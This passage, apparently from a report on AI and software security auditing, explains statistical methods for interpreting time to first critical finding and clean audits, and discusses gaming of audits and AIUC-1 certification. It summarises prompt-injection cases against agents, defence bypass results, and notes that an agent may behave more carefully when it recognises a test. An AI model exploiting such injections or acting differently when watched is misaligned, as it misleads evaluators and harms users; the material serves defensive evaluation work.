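Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how many people were searching or how skilled they were, so the later decline may partly reflect less searching. Their counts also leave out one benefit of good practice, the protections OpenBSD's developers added to make flaws less damaging without removing them. Those protections could delay a first *critical* finding.

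In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. Flaws per line of code generally fell in both products, although recent versions may look better than they are because people haven't had time to find all their flaws. New code didn't become reliably safer, and most of the improvement seems to have come from repairing old code. A long time to a first finding may therefore reflect years of repairs more than how carefully the maker writes code now.

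The two products also differed in how long their flaws lasted:

| | OpenBSD | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of undiscovered flaws per million lines, counting only those found later | 3.9 | 45.9 |
| Median time from a flaw's introduction to its patch | 477 days | 308 days |

OpenBSD and Firefox both usually published a patch by the day a flaw became public, so OpenBSD's flaws probably lasted longer because people took longer to find them, not because its developers were slow to fix them. The later findings may reflect good security practice, since OpenBSD had far fewer known flaws and its developers had checked the whole code base by hand. But Firefox has many more users, attracts more researchers and pays bounties, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this extra attention may have biased the comparison.

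### When better practice goes with more reported flaws

*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) directly compares developers' security practices with the flaws reported in their software. It covers 2,422 packages from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python software. It uses Scorecard, a tool that automatically rates open-source projects from 0 to 10 on practices such as reviewing code before accepting it. Each extra point on the total score was associated with about 0.5 more reported flaws.

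The relationship was weak, and the score accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in reported flaws. The sample also left out packages with no reported flaws, so a package that good practice had kept free of them couldn't count as evidence for good practice.

Zahan and colleagues suggest that popularity may explain the result. The packages averaged 72 million downloads a year, and widely used software gets more testing and more attacks. Well-run projects may also search their own code harder and disclose more of what they find. The study couldn't test either explanation.

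Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, studied 146,951 npm packages and accounted for age, size, popularity and number of contributors. This time, higher total Scorecard scores went with fewer flaws. Part of that link may exist because the total normally includes a check for unrepaired flaws. Code review on its own still went with more flaws, which they take as a sign that reviewers detect flaws others miss.

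The two studies may disagree largely because they counted different things. The earlier one counted every flaw ever reported in a package, while the later one counted flaws still open, including those in other software the package relied on. A project that searches hard and repairs quickly would have many past flaws on record but few open ones. The time to a first finding is closer to the earlier count, because both depend on how hard people look.

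Neither study measured that time, but a simple example shows how attention could reverse the expected order. Suppose a careful maker's product has three critical flaws and ten outside testers, while a careless maker's has ten flaws and one tester. If each tester finds each flaw at a rate of 0.01 a month, the average times to the first finding are:

| | Careful maker | Careless maker |
|---|---|---|
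| Calendar time | 3.3 months | 10 months |
| Testers' working time | 33 months | 10 months |

The careless maker looks three times as good in calendar time, but measuring person-hours ranks the makers correctly. Person-hours can still mislead. A careless maker could buy one thorough test, fix everything it revealed, and do very well in the retailer's audit a week later. The first finding would come late, but the maker would have no routine for keeping new flaws out of the next version.

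### How quickly makers repair what testers find

Repair speed is more direct evidence of a maker's security routine, and it seems to have little to do with how serious the maker's findings are. Cyentia Institute's *High Performance in a High-Risk Environment?* uses data from the testing company Cobalt to describe results from thousands of organisations. The fastest tenth repaired half of their high-risk findings within 10 days. The slowest group took about 250 days, 25 times as long.

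Cyentia Institute compared the share of each organisation's findings that testers had rated high-risk, and both the fast and slow groups were spread across the whole range. One organisation was among the fastest even though more than 60 percent of its findings were high-risk. An organisation's mix of findings was a poor guide to how quickly it repaired them. But a share isn't a count, so an organisation with two findings could look the same as one with two hundred, and the fast organisations might still have had fewer serious problems.

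If repairs continue at a steady rate, a maker with a half-life of 10 days will have about 12 percent of its high-risk findings left after a month, while one with a half-life of 250 days will have about 92 percent left. Either maker could have given the retailer the same figure of 36 person-hours, but the retailer's customers would be exposed for much longer with the second.

Slow repair isn't always a sign of neglect, however. When Zahan and Williams compared similar packages, those with better practice scores took about 75 days longer on average to replace vulnerable components, although a simpler analysis had suggested the opposite. Good scores were associated with faster replacement in larger, newer projects with many contributors, and with slower replacement in small, old ones. A small team may have too few people to do both the extra checks and the repairs.

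### What kind of flaw came first?

Christey (2006), in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, argued that a long history of bugs doesn't show how secure a product is now. He preferred to look at who had audited it, how extensively, and how complex the flaws were. Cowan (2006) replied that past performance is often one of the best predictors available, because security changes only when something intervenes, such as the developer learning about security, and then only gradually.

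Cowan's argument is strongest when the past flaws were basic ones, since a maker who forgot one standard check has probably forgotten others. Christey (2007), in *Unforgivable Vulnerabilities*, later proposed five criteria for recognising such flaws:

- Many other developers have made the same mistake before.
- Books and articles explain the problem.
- The flaw is obvious to anyone who considers possible attacks.
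- The simplest form of the attack works.
- Someone could find it within five minutes.

A flaw is "unforgivable" if it meets the first two criteria and at least two of the others, so being found quickly is neither necessary nor sufficient for a flaw to be unforgivable. Christey gives the example of format string flaws, a programming mistake that was well known by 2007 but rare in 2001. Even if someone had found one within five minutes in 2001, it wouldn't have counted as unforgivable. A password built permanently into a program can take much longer than five minutes to find, yet Christey includes it among his candidates for unforgivable flaws.

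Christey, who had worked on a catalogue of more than 25,000 flaws, describes a typical order in which people find a product's flaws. They first find obvious mistakes in the most important functions, then incomplete repairs and variants that get around simple defences. Once the maker has systematically removed the common types, people find rarer ones, and eventually some that only experts can find with great effort. Parts of the same product can be at different stages, so an agent could have a well-tested login system and still be at the first stage in how it handles planted instructions.

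This order makes an early, obvious flaw much better evidence about practice than a late, unusual one. Suppose auditors find a basic flaw within an hour in 30 percent of products from careless makers and 3 percent of products from careful ones. That finding favours "careless" by 10 to 1. If they find an unfamiliar kind of flaw after weeks of work in 25 percent of products from careless makers and 20 percent from careful ones, that finding favours "careless" by only 1.25 to 1.

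Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since shifted the emphasis from finding a flaw to preventing it. NCSC's *A method to assess 'forgivable' vs 'unforgivable' vulnerabilities* scores each preventive measure from 1 to 3 on its cost, its obscurity and its technical difficulty. A measure with a total of 3 or 4 is easy, 5 or 6 is medium, and 7 to 9 is hard. A flaw is unforgivable if easy measures would have prevented it. Checking input scores 3, confining a program so that it can do less damage scores 5, and secure design scores 7. These scores assume that the maker adds the measure early, because adding it to a finished product costs far more.

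By this method, the database mistake in McKinsey's Lilli would probably count as unforgivable, because NCSC lists two easy measures against it. Yet CodeWall's agent found it more than two years after launch, so a late finding can also come from a missing basic check.

The email assistant's flaw is harder to classify. Prompt injection meets Christey's first two criteria, and anyone who considered what a stranger might write in an email could have foreseen the attack. By his criteria, the flaw is unforgivable if a plain instruction was enough, even though the testers needed 36 person-hours to find it, but forgivable if only an elaborate message worked. Under NCSC's method, it would probably be forgivable either way, because no simple check of incoming text reliably stops prompt injection. The maker could have prevented the leak by limiting which customers' records the assistant can open while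 answering an email, but NCSC rates separating privileges as medium, with a score of 6.

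## What does an audit that finds nothing show?

A clean audit, one without a critical finding, shows that the same auditors would probably take, on average, at least a third of the audit's length to find a critical flaw. It also lowers the probability that the product has any critical flaw, by an amount that depends mostly on the auditors' detection power, the probability that they would have found such a flaw if there was one.

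### The rule of three

Suppose an audit lasts *T* hours and the discovery rate Λ stays constant. The chance that the auditors find nothing critical is e^(−ΛT), which falls to 5 percent when ΛT is about 3. If the rate were higher than 3/*T*, fewer than one audit in twenty would end clean. So, with 95 percent confidence,

Λ < 3/T

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a clean audit of 80 hours, the discovery rate is probably below 0.0375 per hour, so such an auditor would need an average of at least about 27 hours to find something critical. If the email assistant's testers had found nothing critical in their 210 person-hours, that minimum would be about 70 person-hours, or a week's work for two people.

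The rule also applies to attempts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a model with no harmful answers to 520 test prompts has a harm rate below 0.57 percent. At a rate of 0.57 percent, an attacker who sent a thousand similar prompts would succeed about six times.

This calculation treats the prompts as independent, but people often write them in families based on the same template. With 25 prompts per family and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, Kaur's correction makes 520 prompts equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 2 percent.

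Counting attempts is even more misleading when testers adapt. Kaur counts a hundred messages from an expert as one trial if the expert adjusts each message to the last reply. If one such campaign finds nothing, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the chance that another would succeed is 95 percent, so almost any success rate remains possible. Ten separate campaigns that find nothing lower the limit to 26 percent, and 59 lower it to 5 percent.

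Counting hours avoids this problem but assumes that the last hour was as productive as the first. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) points out that when a testing program learns as it searches, its chance of finding a particular error rises over time. Human testers also learn. If they spent the first 20 of their 80 hours learning the product, only 60 hours of searching count, and the minimum falls from 27 hours to 20. Testers who run out of ideas cause the opposite error, because their last hours contribute little.

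Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a prediction instead of a limit. If an observer starts with no view about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that the program runs for another *t* hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). For the 80-hour audit, this gives a 9 percent chance of a critical finding in the next 8 hours and an even chance in the next 80. Their formula also assumes a constant rate, and they derived it for ordinary failures rather than attacks.

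### How likely is a flaw after a clean audit?

Suppose 70 of every 100 products like the email assistant have a critical flaw, and the testers' detection power is 60 percent. The testers find a flaw in 42 of the 70 and miss it in the other 28. The 30 products without a critical flaw also pass, so 28 of the 58 that pass have a critical flaw. A clean audit therefore reduces the probability of a critical flaw from 70 percent to 48 percent.

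The result depends on both starting figures:

| Probability of a critical flaw before the audit | After a clean audit with 30% detection power | With 60% | With 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% | 15% | 4% |
| 70% | 62% | 48% | 19% |
| 95% | 93% | 88% | 66% |

The bottom row may be the most realistic for agents that read strangers' messages, if Willison is right that they all share the same weakness. In that case, the product would probably have a critical flaw even if very good auditors found none.

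Detection power is similar to "testability" in software testing, which *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) describes as how likely a faulty program is to fail when someone tests it. Few buyers know their auditors' detection power. The testers discussed earlier found six of the ten seeded flaws, which puts their detection power between 26 and 88 percent, so the 48 percent could be as high as 63 percent or as low as 22 percent.

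An audit is also more likely to find something when there are more flaws. If the testers have an independent 60 percent chance of finding each flaw, they have an 84 percent chance of finding at least one of two. A clean audit is therefore better evidence that a product doesn't have many flaws than that it doesn't have one well-hidden flaw.

The amount of evidence needed depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose the retailer thinks using an assistant with a critical flaw would cost ten times as much as needlessly delaying a sound one. By Kaur's rule, it should use the assistant only if the odds of a flaw are at most 1 to 10. Starting from a 70 percent chance of a flaw, it needs evidence that favours "no flaw" by about 23 to 1, but the clean audit provides only 2.5 to 1. Four clean audits would be enough if the teams missed flaws independently of one another.

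Kaur also argues against dismissing clean results. If a model gives harmful answers either 1 percent or 0.5 percent of the time, 520 prompts with no harmful answers favour the lower rate by about 14 to 1. If the two rates are 0.01 and 0.005 percent, the same result favours the lower one by only 1.03 to 1. A fixed set of prompts can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. An attack that works once in ten thousand random tries is rare in this sense, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly.

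### Doubt about the auditor

The calculations so far assume that the auditors were able to find the flaw. In the earlier example, the first critical finding takes 8 hours on average for the weak product and 80 hours for the strong one. The chance of no critical finding in 80 hours is then e^(−10) for the weak product and e^(−1) for the strong one, so an 80-hour audit without one favours "strong" by e^9, or about 8,100 to 1.

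Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the auditor can't see this kind of flaw at all and so would find nothing in either product. The chance of a clean audit becomes 0.2 + 0.8e^(−10), or about 0.20, for the weak product and 0.2 + 0.8e^(−1), or about 0.49, for the strong one. The same 80 hours without a finding would then favour "strong" by only about 2.5 to 1.

| Clean hours | Auditor surely competent | 5% chance of a blind auditor | 20% chance |
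|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.5 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 30 | 29 to 1 | 9.7 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |
| 80 | 8,100 to 1 | 8.0 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 160 | 66 million to 1 | 3.6 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 400 | More than 10^19 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.0 to 1 |

In the last two columns, the evidence gets stronger and then weaker as clean hours add up. Both products have critical flaws, and a competent auditor would have a 99 percent chance of finding one within 400 hours, even in the strong product. An auditor who has found nothing by then is probably blind to the flaw, and a blind auditor gets the same result for every product.

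The 400 clean hours could also mean that the product has no critical flaws. But with a 20 percent chance of a blind auditor, no number of clean hours can favour "no critical flaw" over "weak" by more than 5 to 1. If the probability of a critical flaw was 70 percent before the audit, a clean audit can't lower it below about 32 percent.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) examines this effect in archaeology, legal evidence and cryptography. It finds that even a surprisingly low chance of systemic failure makes high confidence very difficult to reach. Some analyses of the tests cryptographers use to check whether a number is prime leave out such failures, and so understate the rate of wrong answers by a factor of up to 2^80.

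A 20 percent chance is plausible for AI auditors. In the university network study, one agent refused the task and another struggled with graphical pages, so either could have found nothing in a product with an obvious flaw.

The remedy is to test the auditor on a product known to have the kind of flaw the audit is looking for, which Kaur calls a positive control. An auditor who finds that flaw can clearly detect at least some flaws of its kind. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such controls but almost never report how often their testers succeed on them, and without that figure nobody can judge how much a clean result shows. A control can still make the audit look more reliable than it is if the agent recognises that it is being tested and behaves more carefully than usual.

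A clean audit is also weak evidence of security if the auditors usually break products that are secure enough. Suppose a campaign breaks 90 percent of unacceptable products and 10 percent of acceptable ones. One clean campaign then favours "acceptable" by 9 to 1. If it instead breaks 85 percent of acceptable products, a clean campaign favours "acceptable" by only 1.5 to 1, and even five clean campaigns provide less evidence than one did in the first case. This is a practical problem for agents, since most of the models in the Gray Swan competition broke their rules in nearly every scenario after a hundred attacks.

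### Estimating what the auditors missed

Coverage, the share of a product that the auditors examined, is the easiest thing to check. The email assistant's testers could list its tools, permissions and sources of text, and record which ones they attacked. If they never tried to plant anything in its memory of earlier conversations, the minimum of 70 person-hours doesn't apply to flaws there.

An audit that covers every part of an agent can still leave some kinds of input untested. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. A clean result on one kind of input doesn't limit how much an agent might fail on another, unless there is reason to expect it to behave similarly on both. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't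 show how well the test prompts represent real attacks.

A second team can help estimate how much the first one missed. Suppose two teams test copies of the email assistant separately and neither finds a critical flaw. The first finds 12 lesser flaws and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. Since the first team found 6 of the second team's 10, it seems to find about 60 percent of the lesser flaws. If its 12 are 60 percent of the total, there are about 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain unfound.

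Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake from how many they catch twice. If the two samples contain n₁ and n₂ individuals, with *m* in both, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂/m. A common variant, the Chapman estimate, is

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

which gives 19.4 lesser flaws for the two teams. For critical flaws, all three counts are zero, so the Chapman estimate is also zero, even if the teams barely looked.

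The lesser flaws can still indicate the teams' detection power. The first team misses about 40 percent of them and the second about 50 percent. If their misses are independent, and critical flaws are as easy to find as lesser ones, both teams would miss a given critical flaw 20 percent of the time. Their combined detection power is then 80 percent, and the probability of a critical flaw falls from 70 percent to 32 percent instead of to 48 percent.

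Two audit teams are unlikely to miss flaws independently. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem with programs that separate teams write for the same task. Such programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so two versions together are less reliable than they would be if their failures were independent. Audit teams will likewise tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. Their findings then overlap more than independent findings would, which makes the estimate of remaining flaws too low.

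Critical flaws may also be easier or harder to find than lesser ones. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) reports that severe flaws in Chromium and Firefox were more likely than lesser ones to be found by more than one person. This might mean the teams' detection power for critical flaws is above 80 percent. But severe flaws earn higher rewards, so more people may have been looking for them.

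Poor record-keeping can raise the estimate instead. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how ecologists who misread an animal's genes create a "ghost", an animal that they count once and never catch again. Similarly, if the two audit teams described two of their six shared flaws so differently that nobody matched them, the Chapman estimate would rise from 19.4 to 27.6. Such estimates are hard to check. When Eick and colleagues applied the method to 13 software review sessions, they didn't know the true number of defects in any of them.

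*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers a fuzzer that runs for 300 hours without finding a vulnerability, and concludes that capture-recapture can't estimate how many remain. In automated testing, it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and the results of two runs aren't independent.

The estimate is also useful only while the code stays much the same. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) notes that if developers change the code quickly enough, they can add flaws faster than they fix them.

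### Counting rare behaviour

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a different method from ecology. An ecologist who has seen many species only once in a forest should expect to find more new species there. Böhme applied the same idea to the paths that inputs take through a program's code. He ran a fuzzer for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use, and found no crashes.

After one day, the fuzzer had tried 124.8 million inputs, and 95 paths had each appeared only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input takes a new path is

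95 ÷ 124,800,000 ≈ 8 in 10 million

A crash would count as a new path, so this is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash, which Böhme calls the residual risk. The estimate was 7 in a million after the first twelve hours, and it fell by a factor of about nine over the next twelve.

The rule of three gives a limit about thirty times lower for the same run, but it assumes independent inputs with a constant chance of success, whereas this fuzzer builds on its earlier discoveries. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding when to stop. By the end of the first day, the fuzzer had found about 98 percent of the paths it was ever likely to reach, and six more days added two percentage points.

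Böhme also tried estimating the chance from the wait for the most recent new path. Like the time to a first critical finding, that estimate rests on a single wait, and it sometimes changed by a factor of up to 10,000 within seconds.

The method can also be applied to people's findings. In the student contest, 16 of the 98 discoveries were flaws that only one team found, which suggests roughly a 16 percent chance that the next discovery would be new. An agent's auditor could count sequences of tool calls instead. If 23 of 1,150 attempts each led to a sequence that appeared only once, about one attempt in fifty would still be producing new behaviour, and it would probably be too early to stop.

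Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that the Good-Turing method often greatly overstates the risk when auditors count pieces of code instead of whole paths. In their hypothetical example, the hundredth test runs about a thousand pieces of code that no earlier test had reached. The Good-Turing estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability can't exceed 1. Their method instead counts the tests that reached something no other test did. Three of the hundred tests did so, which gives an estimate of 0.03. On real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's.

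Both methods apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. People also choose their inputs deliberately, so a chance of 8 in 10 million per random input is not the chance that a person will break the program.

### Limits that more testing doesn't remove

Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper is about systems such as aircraft controls, which must fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. By their formula, an observer with no prior view would need to see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to give the system even odds of running another billion without failure. Engineers can justify such confidence only if they had strong grounds for it before the test.

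A maker's record gives some grounds for believing its next product is sound, but usually not enough. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer had no view about it beforehand, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five sound products, that is 86 percent. The calculation also assumes that people know the earlier products were sound, which clean audits alone can't establish.

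Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reported that cheaper computing had made much longer tests possible. Confidence then depends more on whether the test equipment works and whether the testers would recognise a failure, which is the same problem as with the blind auditor. They also explained that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and how much people know about similar systems. Some readers had thought they had set a fixed numerical limit.

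Herley (2016) argues more generally in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because the next attack may still succeed. IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness* quotes him as saying "you can't ever be sure that something is truly secure".

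So nobody can disprove a claim that a precaution is necessary for security, because they would have to show that a system is secure without it. Herley has used a six-character password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but this doesn't prove that the password is safe. New attacks can justify adding a precaution, but no evidence can justify removing one. Likewise, if a standard required 200-hour audits, no result could prove that 100 hours would have been enough.

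Herley's argument also applies to formal proofs, because they rely on assumptions about what attackers can do. Böhme argues that testing can show the absence of bugs with a certain likelihood. This is compatible with Herley's argument, which is about claims with no time limit, because Böhme's estimate concerns the next input from a particular fuzzer. A test can also disprove the claim "This team will find no critical flaw in version 4.1 within 80 hours." A clean audit can support limited claims like these, but no audit can establish that "the product is secure."

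Attackers can also adapt to a defence in ways its makers never tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 language model defences, most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although the makers of most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

### Two products that broke after expert checks

In July 2017, according to Böhme, a hacker stole $31 million from Ethereum, a blockchain platform, by exploiting a flaw in software that implemented a formally verified protocol. The verification had covered the protocol's cryptography but not the software, so the proof could be correct without protecting the owners' money from this attack.

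The audit of Comet, Perplexity's browser, is a closer match for an agent audit, although it did find weaknesses. Trail of Bits examined Comet in April 2025, but on 25 July, soon after the launch, Brave still found a way to take over a user's account. The auditors had examined the same kind of weakness, so a narrow scope can't explain the failure. The fixes for the attacks they demonstrated had left other versions open.

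These cases are known because someone broke the products, so they can't show how often an audited product fails.

### Wording a clean result

The email assistant's testers could report 210 hours without a critical finding like this:

> Between 2 and 13 March 2026, three testers experienced in prompt injection spent 210 person-hours attacking version 4.1 of the assistant by email and through its chat window, without access to source code. They confirmed 12 flaws, none critical (CVSS 9.0 or higher). They did not test the memory feature. The same team found six of ten flaws planted in a copy of the assistant. Assuming a constant discovery rate, this team would need at least 70 person-hours on average to find a critical flaw in the parts it tested (95 percent confidence). This result expires on 13 June 2026, or earlier if the maker changes the model, tools, permissions or standing instructions.

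A reader can use the planted flaws to update their own estimate of the probability that a critical flaw remains. Kaur's template for reporting clean results includes similar details, such as the exact number of trials, what counts as one trial and how often the testers succeed on a positive control. Published results rarely include even the basic counts. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm measure with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

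The expiry conditions matter because agents change often. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend listing the assumptions behind every conclusion and having the conclusion lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds.

The benefit of a clean audit can disappear within months if the assistant keeps changing. Suppose the audit reduces the probability of a critical flaw to 48 percent, and the maker then changes the assistant every week. If each change has a 2 percent chance of introducing a critical flaw, and none removes one, the probability is back to 70 percent after 27 weeks. With a 5 percent chance per change, it takes about 11 weeks. The latest expiry date in the sample statement, three months after the audit, would be reasonable at the lower rate and slightly too late at the higher one.

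Some changes need a new test immediately. Replacing the model can undo the resistance that the testers measured, and giving the assistant a tool for larger refunds can make a less serious flaw critical. After a small edit to the standing instructions, it may be enough to rerun the attacks that nearly worked. Brundage and colleagues propose such reviews after a new release or a serious incident, along with continuous automated checks of the parts that change fastest and periodic examinations of things that change more slowly, such as a company's safety culture.

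The minimum of 70 person-hours goes out of date as attackers' tools improve, even if the maker changes nothing. At the pace Lyptus Research estimated, the minimum might fall to about 16 person-hours within a year.

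## How should the time be recorded and reported, and how can it be gamed?

Auditors can make their times comparable by fixing the rules before they start and keeping the same record whether or not they find anything critical. Makers and auditors can still distort the result, though most known tricks have a countermeasure. AIUC-1, a certification for agents, calls for outside tests at least every three months but not for reporting the time to first critical finding.

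### What to write down

If the email assistant's testers had kept working after their first critical finding, their record might look like this:

| Entry | Email assistant |
|---|---|
| Clock | Person-hours, with calendar time and attempts alongside |
| Start | 9 a.m. on the first Monday; setup hours logged separately |
| What counts as confirmed | A second tester reproduces the flaw |
| Severity rule | CVSS 9.0 or higher, scored by someone neither side employs |
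| Version | 4.1, with its model, tools, permissions, memory and standing instructions |
| Access | Email and the chat window; no source code |
| Testers and tools | Three people experienced in prompt injection; the name, settings and token limit of each AI model they used |
| Effort | 210 person-hours and $2,300 of model use |
| Critical findings | At 36, 95 and 170 person-hours; no repairs in between |
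| End of the audit | 210 person-hours, when the budget ran out |

If the testers find nothing critical, the last row gives the censoring time. They should fill in the first six rows before they begin, because anyone who picks the clock afterwards can pick the most flattering one.

An agent's version is hard to record because it can involve more than the model and tools. *Response to Consultation*, filed with the international Financial Stability Board in July 2026 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which runs AIUC-1, lists what an assessment of an agent may need to cover, including the model, its tools, the sources the agent searches, its credentials, any agents it delegates to and the points at which a person must approve an action.

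A buyer also has to trust that the maker sells the version the auditors tested. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) describes an open standard for hardware-attested evidence about running agents. The standard might eventually let a buyer check the version without relying on the maker's word.

### Combining audits into a curve

Records kept by the same rules can be combined into a survival curve, which estimates the share of audits still without a critical finding after each hour. Suppose ten similar teams each audit a different email assistant. Five make a critical finding, and the other five stop without one:

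| Person-hours | Event | Audits still searching just before | Share without a critical finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Critical finding | 10 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 36 | Critical finding | 9 | 90% × 8/9 = 80% |
| 40 | Audit ends clean | 8 | 80% |
| 60 | Critical finding | 7 | 80% × 6/7 = 69% |
| 80 | Audit ends clean | 6 | 69% |
| 90 | Critical finding | 5 | 69% × 4/5 = 55% |
| 100 | Audit ends clean | 4 | 55% |
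| 150 | Critical finding | 3 | 55% × 2/3 = 37% |
| 210 | Two audits end clean | 2 | 37% |

Each time a critical finding occurs, the share of audits without one falls by the fraction of the remaining audits that had a finding at that time. When an audit ends clean, the share stays the same, but fewer audits remain, so each later finding lowers it more. This is the Kaplan–Meier method.

The median time is 150 person-hours, where the curve first drops below half. Averaging only the five successful audits gives about 70 person-hours, and counting the clean ones as if they had succeeded in their last hour gives 99. If the discovery rate were constant, the best estimate of the mean would be the total effort divided by the number of findings, 988/5, or about 198 person-hours. The curve doesn't depend on that assumption, but it can't be used to estimate what happens after 210 person-hours.

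A retailer could use the curve to see that an assistant broken after 36 person-hours did worse than most of its group. The comparison would not be very precise, because the 95 percent interval for the 37 percent estimate runs from about 6 to 69 percent.

The method also assumes that clean audits ended for reasons unrelated to what the testers were about to find. Suppose the maker stopped the 40-hour audit because the testers were an hour away from confirming a critical flaw. Counting that flaw at 41 hours would lower the median from 150 person-hours to 90, so one such cancellation can make a whole group of products look much stronger.

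### Tricks and counter-measures

The first six tricks in this table lengthen the time and would mostly tempt makers. The last three shorten it, which suits an auditor who wants to advertise fast results.

| Trick | Counter-measure |
|---|---|
| Hiring a weak auditor | Plant seeded flaws and publish how many the auditor found |
| Narrowing the scope | List every tool, permission and source of text, and mark which ones the testers attacked |
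| Withholding access | Agree on access in writing and log waiting time separately |
| Disputing severity | Have an outsider score the flaw, and also report the time to the first high-severity finding |
| Hiding trial audits | Register each audit publicly before it begins |
| Stopping an audit early | Record who stopped it, why, and which leads were still open |
| Reusing known flaws | Have testers declare the flaws and attacks they bring, and time new ones separately |
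| Inflating severity | Use the same outside scorer and require a demonstration of the damage |
| Working before the clock starts | Log all earlier contact with the product |

Also reporting the time to the first finding rated high or above leaves less to gain from disputing a severity score. If the email flaw's score drops from 9.0 to 8.9, the time to the first critical finding rises to 95 person-hours, but the time to the first finding rated high or above is still at most 36.

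The most effective trick is probably to commission several audits in secret and publish only a clean one. Suppose a product has one critical flaw and each audit independently has a 60 percent chance of finding it. A maker who commissions three audits and repairs nothing has a 78 percent chance of getting at least one clean report to publish. If audits had to be registered, buyers could see that two others had taken place.

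Private testing can also be legitimate. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* advises makers to test continuously so that they "fail privately" and have time for repairs before the official test. Mindgard sells such testing, but the advice is sound because the repairs make the product safer. The buyer only needs to know how much private testing the maker did.

A signed statement could discourage makers from hiding what they already know. In a sample AI security report from HITRUST, a certification body, the assessed organisation affirms that it has disclosed every deficiency it knows of, including those it thinks are too expensive to fix. An agent's maker could sign a similar statement covering earlier audits and their first findings.

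An audit shouldn't simply ban known attacks, because real attackers use them too. An agent that can be broken by a published attack in ten minutes is unsafe, even if finding a new attack would take weeks. Buyers need both the time to break the agent with a known attack and the time to find a new one. An auditor who reports only the time for known attacks can make almost any agent look weak.

### What AIUC-1 requires

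Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in funding and a plan to provide insurance, audits and certification for agents. The July 2026 release of its standard calls for outside testing at least quarterly. The tests cover harmful or irrelevant answers, invented facts, unauthorised use of tools, and attacks such as prompt injection.

AIUC does the technical testing itself. An outside auditor, accredited by AIUC but chosen by the maker, examines policies, settings and records. AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate, which lasts a year.

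Sigman (2026), who works for Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says in *What is AIUC-1?* that the whole certification process usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps and helps the maker close them before running its technical tests. According to Mindgard, makers can also repair flaws found in testing and have them retested. Two products could therefore hold the same certificate even if one resisted every attack and the other failed in the first minute and was then repaired.

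The standard calls for records of what the testers examined, what they found and how long repairs took, but not of person-hours or the time to any finding. It also lets each maker set severity grades to suit its own business and tolerance for risk, so a critical finding at one certified company might not count as critical at another.

Public announcements give numbers of tests instead of hours. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories (Limebear, *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*). A certified company receives a full report that breaks down the results, but a buyer would have to ask for it.

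The accounting firm KPMG certified an agent that interviews its staff. CFO Dive reports that the agent underwent more than 900 tests without a critical or major vulnerability. This is a censored observation, measured in tests. If all 900 had been independent attempts to cause a critical failure, the rule of three would put the chance that any one attempt would succeed below about 0.33 percent.

The real limit is probably higher. Some of the tests looked for problems such as invented facts, and Mindgard points out that AIUC's library of more than 5,000 scenarios contains many versions of the same attacks. If KPMG's tests were grouped as in Kaur's example, the limit would be about 1.1 percent. Neither figure shows how long a skilled person would need to break the agent.

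Some companies publish even less. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* for an AI sales agent covers the tests performed and their scope but deliberately leaves out the findings.

### Zeltser's criticisms

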